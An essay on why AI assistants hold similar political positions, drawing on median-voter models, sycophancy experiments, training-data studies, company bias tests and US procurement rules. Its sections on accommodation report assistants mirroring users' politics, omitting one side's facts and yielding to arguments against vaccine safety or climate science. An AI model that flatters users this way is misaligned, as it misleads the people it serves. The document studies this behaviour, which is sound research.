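Suppose users are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Assistant A gives everyone an answer at 50, the median. Assistant B gives each user the closest answer it can between 30 and 70. A user at 60 gets 60 from B, and a user at 10 gets 30, which is still closer than 50. B's answer is closer for everyone except a user at exactly 50, who gets the same answer from both. A range of positions around the median can therefore beat it, even though Black's theorem shows that no single position can.

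If both assistants could take any position on the line, every user could get their preferred position from either one, and nobody would choose between them on that basis. Competition for users therefore doesn't push providers toward the median on anything they both let vary freely.

Median-voter logic still partly applies if each assistant can adapt only within a limited range. Suppose each can cover 40 points, with A covering 30 to 70 and B covering 0 to 40. B wins the users below 30, the two share those between 30 and 40, and A wins the rest, so A leads by 65% to 35%. B gains users by moving its range inward until it also covers 30 to 70. Both ranges end up centred on the median, but they serve users better than two assistants fixed at 50 would. Everyone between 30 and 70 gets what they want, and a user at 10 is 20 points from the nearest answer instead of 40.

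An assistant still takes a single position in the rules its provider applies to everybody and in its default behaviour for users who have changed no settings and revealed nothing about themselves. Median-voter logic can apply to that default, but the relevant median is that of the users who get it.

### What providers allow to vary

Users can deliberately change an assistant's behaviour through personality settings or custom instructions, which are requests that apply to every conversation. A business that builds a product on a model writes its own system prompt. Memory carries information from old conversations into new ones, so a remark about a church or a trade union may affect an answer months later.

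The assistant may also accommodate users who never asked it to, even if they state no opinion. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests three kinds of political clue: contested terms, premises with a political slant, and information about the user. Someone who asks about the "death tax" instead of the inheritance tax, for example, is using a contested term.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT users can choose the assistant's base style and tone and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. These settings don't cover politics. OpenAI's rules on politics are in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave. Its stated goal is to give people as much freedom to customise the assistant as is safe and feasible. It separates root-level rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, from defaults that users or business customers can override.

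Political neutrality is one of the defaults. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rules in the February 2025 version by level. The user-level rules include "assume an objective point of view" and the rule to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A user may therefore ask ChatGPT to argue for one side. The list separates these rules from a ban on helping with targeted manipulation of people's political views. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since, and its summary of the August 2026 revision mentions no change to the political rules.

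Anthropic likewise adjusts some safeguards for approved researchers but bans sexually explicit content for everyone. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes both companies as aiming for political neutrality, in which a model is equally objective whatever the user's ideology.

By these standards, an assistant should make the conservative case on taxes when a user asks for it, but should not change its account of the facts because a user mentions being conservative. OpenAI calls its document partly a target and does not claim that its models fully meet it yet.

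Someone still has to decide what belongs in the fixed part, and that one decision applies to everyone, as in an election. In 2025, OpenAI compared the public's rankings of possible answers with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity, and the disagreements were concentrated on the limits of acceptable speech.

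### How far do models move toward the user?

In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, one sentence from a self-described conservative moved all six models to the Republican side. The models' answers shifted about eight times as far toward a conservative user as toward a progressive one.

The spatial model offers a simple explanation based on distance. An assistant that starts at 30 has to move 10 points to reach a progressive at 20, but 50 points to reach a conservative at 80. Models further to the left moved more for a conservative, with a correlation of 0.80, though across only six models. If training had instead taught models to resist conservatives, the models furthest to the left should have moved least.

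Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. The models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time when they had no information about the user, 87% when the user was a progressive, and 19% when the user was a conservative. The models thus treated an unidentified user much like a progressive one, although such self-reports may not reflect what produces their answers.

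The experiment's wording may exaggerate the effect. The experiment used the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", which a model could take as a request for a conservative Republican's view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this reading probably explains part of the shift.

Soares and colleagues found the same tendency in Brazil. They gave 21 models 56 pairs of opposing political statements and described the user as left-wing, as right-wing or not at all. Across 47,376 responses, every model shifted its answers toward the user's politics. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models when the user's politics were not given, so one assistant's answers to two people with opposite politics may differ more than two assistants' answers to the same person. The models shifted most on the economy and public security, and least on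 corruption, justice and democratic institutions. Model size did not explain how far a model shifted.

A description of the user and an opinion from the user have different effects on a model's comments. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air-quality standards bring more investment in renewable energy but also higher costs for manufacturers. The researchers asked 13 models to comment on each item alone, then with a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, or both. Three models, two of them from the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

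The table shows the gap between a model's responses to right-wing and left-wing users. A positive number means that it moved toward the user.

| Model | Gap when it knew only the user's group | Gap when it knew only the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi, a Chinese model, moved furthest toward the typical views of the user's group but argued against the user's stated opinions. Llama and Mistral responded more to opinions. Across all 13 models, those that responded more to group labels tended to respond less to opinions (rank correlation −0.76).

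For every model, the description of the user and the user's opinion together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. When the two conflicted, some models followed the description. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS moved 6.8. By adapting to a stereotype, both models ended up further from the views of the person they were answering.

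Fu and colleagues told the models that they were writing for a user with the given background, which may have encouraged some tailoring. The scores are also rough. In a check of 100 responses to both signals, human ratings correlated at 0.63 with the models' average ratings.

The same study also gave five of the models a political character in the system prompt, as a business customer might. The character changed where a model started but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users moved it. If a company gave its assistant a conservative character, the assistant would therefore still shift toward its users' positions.

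Real users also argue back. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 play users who supported a claim, opposed it or were undecided. Claude held five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 assistants on 38 topics. In one version it pressed for the assistant's opinion, and in the other it only argued. The table shows how often an assistant mirrored the user, meaning it ended up endorsing the claim with a supporter and rejecting it with an opponent.

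| Assistant | Topics mirrored when users asked for its opinion | Topics mirrored when users argued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 44.7% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0% | 78.9% |

Gemini seldom mirrored users who asked for its view but nearly always gave way to those who argued. Llama refused to take part in 29.8% of the conversations in which users asked for its opinion, but it almost never refused when users argued instead. So an assistant that declines to give an opinion when asked can still endorse the user's when the user argues.

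Assistants that gave way may have been responding to good arguments rather than flattering the user, since most of the topics have reasonable arguments on both sides and a capable model was making them. But some assistants also gave way to users who disputed vaccine safety, climate change or evolution, where good arguments are a much weaker explanation.

The range from 7.9% to 94.7% also shows that accommodation is not inevitable. Providers differ in how far their assistants accommodate users, even when the assistants' default opinions are alike. The ranking depends on the kind of clue. Kimi K2 looks independent in this test, which used only opinions as clues, but group labels moved its successor more than any other model in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

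### Competition between providers with aims of their own

An assistant can also adapt to users by giving each of them the information they need for a decision. A provider may have reasons to withhold that information if it would prefer a different decision. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* examines when competition overcomes those reasons, so that a user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model.

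One of its examples is a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each values the benefit to the patient but adds a bonus of 0.4 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. If every available drug comes from one company or the other, exactly one of them gets the bonus whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the average of their goals is the patient's benefit plus 0.2. Adding 0.2 to every option doesn't change which drug is best, so the biases cancel out. The doctor's goal is a mixture of the companies' goals, although neither company shares it.

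The set of all such mixtures is called the convex hull. The user's goal lies approximately within it if there are weights w, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a that the user could take and every state of the world y. Here u is the user's utility, U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities, and ε is the largest error. In the example, both weights are ½, c is −0.2 and ε is 0. If there were also a generic drug that earned neither company a bonus, the mixture would overrate the other drugs by 0.2. The best choice of c would then leave an ε of 0.1.

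In the simplest version, the doctor tests every system and then uses the one that helps most. Suppose they all give worse advice than a perfectly aligned system would. Because the doctor's goal is a mixture of the companies' goals, an outcome that is worse for the doctor is also worse for at least one company. That company could do better by offering the perfectly aligned system, which the doctor would then choose. Competition therefore makes bad advice unstable. If the doctor's goal only approximately matches a mixture of the companies' goals, the advice can fall short by an amount that depends on ε.

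This argument holds only if users can tell which system helps them most, all providers could build the better system, and providers care about what users decide rather than about subscription fees.

In the spatial model, if dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, the condition holds when the user's ideal position is a weighted average of the providers' positions. Suppose one provider wants people to keep 20% of their savings in shares and another wants 80%, while the best figure for a particular user is 50%. At 50%, the providers' average dissatisfaction is 900 and the user's is 0. At 60%, the figures are 1,000 and 100. The difference is 900 at every point, so the user's goal is an equal mixture of the providers' goals plus a constant. The condition also holds for a user at 65%, with weights of ¼ on the first provider and ¾ on the second, but it fails for a user at 90% because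 no weighted average of 20 and 80 equals 90.

If providers cluster, their hull shrinks and covers fewer users. This is an inference from the condition, not one of the paper's theorems. If users are spread evenly from 0 to 100, providers at 20 and 80 cover 60% of them, while providers at 45 and 55 cover 10%. If both providers are at 50, as the Hotelling-Downs model predicts, only users at 50 are fully covered. Other users lose the guarantee in proportion to their distance from the hull, though they might still be well served for other reasons.

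However, the hull is made up of providers' preferences, not their assistants' answers. In the doctor's case, competition leads two companies with opposing interests to give the same honest advice, so similar political answers don't prove that the providers' hull is small.

The paper's experiments are encouraging, but their design favours the theory. In one, a model with a particular prompt judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, and 100 rewordings of the prompt stood in for AI systems that tried to match its judgements but fell short. The best mixture came much closer to the original judgements than any single system did. Random errors like these tend to cancel out in a mixture, but errors shared by all providers don't. If every provider's goal were to the left of a conservative user's, no mixture could correct the difference.

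### Many users with conflicting interests

A provider with many users may want to help one and mislead another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* proves that, because of this, an anonymous market, in which each provider must treat all users alike, can serve users badly even when a personalised market would serve them all well.

The proof uses an example that can be illustrated with two rival mining companies. Each wants to know which of 20 sites contains ore, and two AI providers know the answer. A company gets 1 if it digs at the right site, 0 if it digs at the wrong one and 0.1 if it doesn't dig. Provider 1 gets ¼ if company 1 finds the ore and ¾ if company 2 doesn't dig. Provider 2 has the opposite preferences.

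If neither provider reveals anything, a guess is worth only 0.05 on average, so neither company digs, and each provider gets ¾. In the anonymous market, a provider that revealed the site would reveal it to both companies and get only ¼. Both providers therefore reveal nothing, and each company gets 0.1 when it could have had 1.

In the personalised market, provider 1 can raise its own payoff from ¾ to 1 by revealing the site to company 1 alone, as long as provider 2 stays silent. But provider 2 has the same reason to tell company 2. Both companies then learn the site and get 1, while the providers get ¼ each. Both providers would do better if neither told, but neither has a reason to stay silent. The paper compares this to a classic result in economics, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete prices down.

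In general, the personalised market gives every user nearly the benefit of a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the providers share. This holds if each provider's goal divides into separate parts for separate users, and each user's goal is a mixture of the parts that concern them. The conditions are stricter in the anonymous market, where each provider's goal must itself be a mixture of the users' goals. In the simplest case, one way of answering, such as revealing everything the provider knows, must also be best for everybody.

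The paper tested these conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The weaker condition held fairly well, and better with more models, though some groups remained harder to match. Errors were about 40% larger under the stronger condition. The test treats a model's answers as its provider's goals. On that assumption, similar answers would mean a small hull.

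In these theorems, personalisation benefits users because they learn things that help them decide. This does not justify the kind of accommodation that the experiments measured, because an assistant that tells a conservative what conservatives supposedly like to hear may leave that person no better informed.

### Should an assistant adapt to its user's politics?

One objection to accommodating each user is that it flatters people at the expense of informing them. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, 9% of comments left out one side's facts when the models had no information about the user. This rose to 28% when the user gave an opinion and to 20% when the models were given only the user's group. Fu and colleagues consider the omissions harder to notice when only the group is given, because the comments often still look balanced and the user has not expressed a view for them to echo.

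Another worry is that people with different politics will get separate versions of reality. In *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), Zanoni Dias, who worked on the Brazilian study, compares the effect to social media feeds that persuade people everyone agrees with them. An assistant's contradictory answers are harder to expose than a candidate's contradictory promises to two audiences, because conversations with an assistant are private and users rarely compare them. The experiments measured only the models' answers, though, not whether reading them makes people more polarised.

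Defenders of adaptation can reply that a uniform default also favours some users. Buyl and colleagues note that the choice of training data, later training and system prompts can all give a model a political view, intentionally or not. Törnberg and Schimmel found that progressives who reveal nothing about themselves already get mostly answers that suit their views, while conservatives have to declare a political identity to get them. If providers stopped adapting to users but left their defaults unchanged, progressives would keep that advantage.

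This is a fair criticism of current defaults, but it supports changing them as much as it supports adapting answers to each user. In Stray and colleagues' ratings, liberals and conservatives approved of balanced answers almost equally, so a single default for everyone need not favour one side by much. It would still disappoint some people on issues such as abortion, where conservatives clearly preferred an answer on their own side.

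The reply is more convincing for changes that users request. Someone who asks for the conservative case knows it is one side of an argument, and can also ask for both sides, as Dias recommends. But when an assistant infers a user's politics from an old conversation, the user may not know that a neighbour would have received a different answer, or that the inference was wrong.

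## What besides the user base could make assistants alike?

Rival providers train their assistants on much of the same text, study one another's published work and sell to the same governments. Any of these could make the assistants alike even if nobody ever chose one for its stances. A pattern expected from users' influence but not from these other causes would be better evidence of that influence than similarity alone.

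### Similar answers to questions that divide nobody

Models give similar answers even to requests unrelated to politics or caution. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time or describing a range of phone cases. They took 100 such requests from real conversations and had each model answer each one 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail.

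They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 81%, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing the phone cases. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models, whereas a single model would have supplied all 50 if every model had a distinct style.

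The median user is a poor explanation for this similarity. Metaphors about time can't be ordered along a single scale, so they have no median, and a company that sells phone cases would rather have a different slogan from its competitor. Something else is making the models alike, and it could affect their political answers too. Jiang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they mention shared data sources and training on text that other models wrote as possible causes.

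The likeness is probably smaller than the percentages suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same question score fairly high on similarity because they share a topic and a format. When they compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, the typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same question passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't account for all of the similarity. Neither study had people answer the same requests, so they don't show whether models are more alike than human writers.

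Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of these compared it to a river. Time produced some of the least varied metaphors of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, so models that share a default answer can still give others.

### Training on other models' answers

A provider can train a model on answers that another model wrote, a technique called distillation. This may be deliberate, because generated examples cost less than human ones, or accidental, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. Either way, the new model can pick up the older one's refusals and stances along with its skills. Two companies that train on the same model's answers could end up with similar assistants without looking at each other's.

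Distillation should leave traces that user demand would not, such as shared mistakes and odd turns of phrase. Users may want a moderate answer about taxes, but they don't care whether two assistants word it identically. The phone-case slogan looks like such a trace, although both models could have learned it from ordinary advertising. Comparing models from before and after the release of a popular assistant would give better evidence. If distillation matters, the later models should resemble that assistant more closely and share more of its mistakes.

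### The politics of the training text

Companies could also end up with politically similar assistants by separately collecting training text from the same web. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training text of three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because their datasets don't overlap. They used two AI models to classify large samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

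Only about one document in twenty was politically engaged. In the datasets for pretraining, the first and longest stage, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In two datasets used later to train OLMo as an assistant, the ratios were 6.28 and 4.46 to one. The classifiers might have the same political bias they were meant to detect, but a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets showed the same imbalance in three of the pretraining datasets.

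Ceron and colleagues then measured which side the documents took on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The pattern was nearly the same across the pretraining datasets, with an average correlation of 0.96. The models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. OLMo already leaned in the same directions before its training as an assistant.

So a company can collect its own data and still end up with much the same political mixture as its rivals. The correlation between a model's stances and its training data doesn't prove that the data caused the stances. Because the datasets are so alike, a model's stances would probably correlate almost as well with another model's data. Testing for causation would require retraining a model on a different mixture and seeing whether its stances changed.

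Base models, which have finished only pretraining, help to separate this cause from users' influence. They just continue text, and companies don't offer them to the public as assistants, so any lean they show can't be a response to users' complaints or ratings. Users could still affect what happens next, because a provider might correct a lean that its users disliked and leave one that they didn't mind.

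### What later training adds

Later training moved models away from the public's median in an early American test, whereas it should move them toward the median if providers adjusted them to suit the public. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had each model choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times. The base version of Llama 3 chose Biden 85 times and the base version of Mixtral chose him 47 times, but both chose him every time after later training. Qwen chose him every time in both versions. The base models' descriptions of the two candidates' policies also favoured Biden less than the finished models' did.

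American voters were almost evenly divided in 2024, so training moved Mixtral from near the median voter to the Democratic end. If the providers were trying to please their users, those users must have been far more Democratic than the electorate. The providers might also have had no such aim, and the lean might have come from their training methods.

Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, can also push models from different countries apart. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven pairs of base and finished models on imaginary disputes between countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the model is asked which side acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles to cancel out any preference for one kind of action.

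Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. In English, post-training made all three Western models less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese models more favourable. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from slightly below even odds of siding with China to about 18 to 1 in favour. But Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly pro-China. Six of the seven models shifted toward their developer's side, which could be chance with so few models, although a test that accounts for the size of the changes is statistically significant.

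This seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that OLMo's base version already had the lean, but the two studies measured different things. The web contains many arguments about welfare and the environment, so a model can learn which side is more common, but it has less to copy when asked about imaginary airspace disputes. Base models are also hard to question because they often ignore instructions. Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may have had preferences that the test didn't bring out.

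Shared raters could explain why later training has similar effects at rival companies. A contractor that supplies raters to several providers may give them the same people, or train different people to the same standard. Reward models learn from such ratings and can spread the raters' preferences to other developers who reuse the models. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that several open-source reward models gave left-leaning statements higher scores than right-leaning ones. The best way to isolate this cause would be to follow a provider that changed contractors but kept the same users.

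There is also evidence that caution depends on what the comparisons reward. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested OLMo at each stage of its training. In the Instruct version, a preference for harmless options appeared mainly when developers trained the model on comparisons between assistants' replies. The Think version went through the same stages, but its preference stayed near where it started because its comparisons were about the quality of reasoning. Providers whose comparisons reward the same kind of reply could therefore end up with similarly cautious assistants, whatever their users want.

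Providers also share training goals. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest makes it lean left, because these goals contain assumptions that go with left-leaning principles. This may partly explain why assistants are alike, but "inevitability" is too strong. Conservatives also value honesty and want to avoid harm, but they disagree with progressives about which policies cause harm. A model can pursue all three goals and still present both sides of a dispute over the minimum wage.

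### Two companies' definitions of "unbiased"

Assistants can also become alike when providers copy one another's published standards or try to score well on the same tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, both published in the autumn of 2025, each describe a way to measure political bias.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
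|---|---|---|
| An unbiased assistant | Stays objective however slanted the question is | Helps opposing sides equally well |
| Test material | About 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic with five political slants | 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, on 150 topics |
| What it checks for | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Unequal quality of help, whether answers mention opposing views, refusals |
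| Judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models | OpenAI's own | Six models from five companies |

OpenAI found little bias in its models' answers to neutral questions and a moderate amount in their answers to emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias, but that figure includes responses on nonpolitical topics, so it doesn't measure how often answers to political questions are biased.

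On Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The scores aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without them. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can affect the scores considerably.

The same assistant can score differently under the two definitions. One that enthusiastically agrees with whoever is asking might score well for even-handedness, since both sides get equally thorough help, but OpenAI's test would penalise it for amplifying users' views. OpenAI also counts a needless refusal as a form of bias, while Anthropic reports refusals separately.

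Neither company defines an unbiased answer as the median person's view. Like Stray and colleagues' maximum equal approval, Anthropic's test does not depend on how many people are on each side. Providers that trained for these tests would therefore converge on a way of handling disagreement rather than on a middle position. Users with many different opinions might accept that approach.

Anthropic reports that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human raters agreed with each other only 85% of the time. That shows consistency, but both models could be wrong if they have acquired the same lean from similar data. The judges also make different mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Human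 readers are a useful check. In Stray and colleagues' ratings, liberals approved of the default answers of a later model, GPT-5.4, noticeably more than conservatives did.

Anthropic published its test materials for other developers to use, and it wants the industry to agree on a shared standard. This makes imitation possible but doesn't show that it has happened. Publication can't explain why Gemini, Grok and Claude were already within three points of one another. Better evidence of imitation would be GPT and Llama later catching up on the published test but not on a similar test that their developers had never seen. If users were the cause, scores should improve on both tests.

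### What the US government requires of its suppliers

A large customer can make suppliers alike by setting the same conditions for all of them. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (signed July 23, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

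The order applies to what the government buys, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Suppliers may not *intentionally* build partisan judgements into a model's answers, so the rule doesn't seem to cover a slant that a model picks up from the web by accident. Even deliberate judgements are allowed if the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A company could therefore comply by being open about its assistant's slant, without moving closer to its competitors.

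The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Its main requirements are these:

- New contracts for language models must include terms on the two principles. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract through an option.
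- Vendors must supply a policy on acceptable use, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles.
- Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, details of filters and the results of bias tests. One example it gives is testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which is also Anthropic's method.
- If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. Under the order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the system.

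Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it there. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they obtain under free open-source licences. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

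Individual agencies have since added their own rules. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) made procedures for following the guidance mandatory throughout the department. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a standard AI clause. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to parts of it, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause on October 1, before formal rulemaking and with some changes in response to comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and it took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon then issued guidance to its own purchasing officials,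 which Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes as supporting the two principles.

These rules are now in force, but their effect on public assistants is uncertain. A provider may find it easier to change one model for everyone than to maintain a separate federal version. It can also meet an agency's wishes with a separate system prompt and leave the public product unchanged. Anthropic says business customers who build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, which would allow assistants built on one model to differ.

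State officials have applied pressure less formally. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta explain chatbot answers that ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A demand like this gives a company a reason to avoid such rankings even if most of its users like them.

Comparing companies before and after the federal rules appeared could help separate government pressure from the influence of users. If the rules matter, companies that sell to agencies should change after the rules appear, and companies that don't should change less. The available evidence on timing is weak. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the Swiss questionnaire, and six pairs moved in each direction. But most of the period in which those models appeared was before the order. Even if three quarters of all such pairs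 moved the same way, a test with 12 pairs would have had about a 39% chance of detecting it.

### Do assistants for different publics hold different positions?

If competition for users sets an assistant's position, assistants that serve different publics should take different positions, each near its own public's median. They should stay alike if the cause is instead shared data, distillation or common training methods. Comparing assistants across publics is the most useful way to separate the effect of users from these other causes, and the two main studies seem to reach opposite conclusions.

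Barmettler found no sign that a model's country of origin affected its position on Swiss policy (p = 0.872). This is weak evidence against the idea that users shape models' positions. Chinese, French and American companies have different publics at home, but where a company is based is a poor guide to who uses its models. DeepSeek and Qwen have users around the world, and a French company may sell mainly to businesses abroad.

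Another difficulty is that all the questions were in German and about Switzerland, so every model had the same clues about who was asking. If assistants adapt to whoever is asking, they might all have answered for the same imagined Swiss user. The user-pull account could then predict similar answers in this test even from companies with very different customers.

Barmettler argues that the similarity between Chinese and Western models counts against pretraining data as its cause, and considers preference training the leading candidate. The first claim is doubtful because Ceron and colleagues found almost the same political pattern in separately collected datasets, so companies in different countries could train on different text and still get similar stances. But those datasets were mostly English, so they don't show whether Chinese companies' text has the same pattern.

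Buyl and colleagues found that models' descriptions of political figures varied with the company's region and the language of the question. Providers could produce this pattern by catering to different publics, expressing their own views or obeying different laws. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese provider whose assistant praises the country's leaders may therefore be complying with the law, whether or not the median user agrees with the praise.

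A comparison within China removes some of this ambiguity. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, when answering in Chinese, was more favourable to figures associated with central planning and economic strategy, while Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was targeting the domestic market and Alibaba an international one. Different intended users might explain the difference, but nationality can't, since both companies are Chinese. However, this is only one pair of companies, and their data and training methods may also differ. They may also have faced different legal pressure, because Baidu's model powers a consumer service in China while anyone can download Alibaba's.

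Bladon and Bent's results are harder to attribute to users. They studied seven small models that developers anywhere can download, so the Chinese and Western models compete for many of the same people. Yet the two groups tended to move in opposite directions on China during post-training. The makers' own views, their raters or their governments seem more likely causes than the people who download the models, unless each company was designing for users at home.

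Truth Search and Gab's Arya are American assistants sold to conservative users on their politics, but only Arya gave conservative answers in Brookings' tests, perhaps because Truth Search uses Perplexity's system. A conservative user base was therefore not enough to make an assistant conservative, although Arya's answers show that shared technology has not made every assistant liberal.

### Following a provider when its public changes

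Comparing companies at one moment leaves too many differences between them. Researchers could instead follow one provider before and after its potential users change, alongside a rival whose public stays the same. The estimated effect of the new public is

(provider's position after − before) − (rival's position after − before).

For example, assistants A and B might both start at 40 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). A's company then launches it in a more conservative country, which moves the median of the people A could win from 42 to 52, while B stays out. A year later, A is at 46 and B is at 43. Both companies have trained on newer web text and faced the same rules at home, so B's 3-point shift is an estimate of the effect of those causes. The other 3 points of A's shift are an estimate of the effect of A's new potential users, and are far fewer than the 10 points the median moved.

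The relevant median is that of everyone a provider could win, since sellers in Hotelling's model move toward the middle of the whole market. If assistant A took some of assistant B's users through a deal to come preinstalled on phones, that median would not change. A might still drift toward its new users' views because it trains on their ratings, but this would be an effect of feedback, not of competition for the median.

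The reason A's user base changed also matters. Grok's users on X are disproportionately Republican, but they may have come because of its politics, in which case its politics shaped its user base and not the reverse. Entry into a new country is a better test if the provider chose the country for reasons such as language or regulation. Researchers would also need to know whether A changed its raters or training methods at the same time, because either change could produce the same shift.

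The questions should reveal nothing about the asker, or answers tailored to the asker could be mistaken for a change in the assistant's default. Researchers should also put the questions to the finished assistant, in the same language and from the same country each time. If A gave conservative answers only in the new country and kept its old ones elsewhere, it would be serving two publics separately, and researchers would be wrong to look for a single worldwide median.

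Developers of open models could run the opposite experiment, keeping the intended users the same and changing the training data. They could train OLMo on a different mix of political text, or on comparisons from a different group of raters, and ask it the same questions again. Even without identifying a single cause, the two experiments together would show how much an assistant's answers change when its intended users change and how much they change when only its training does.
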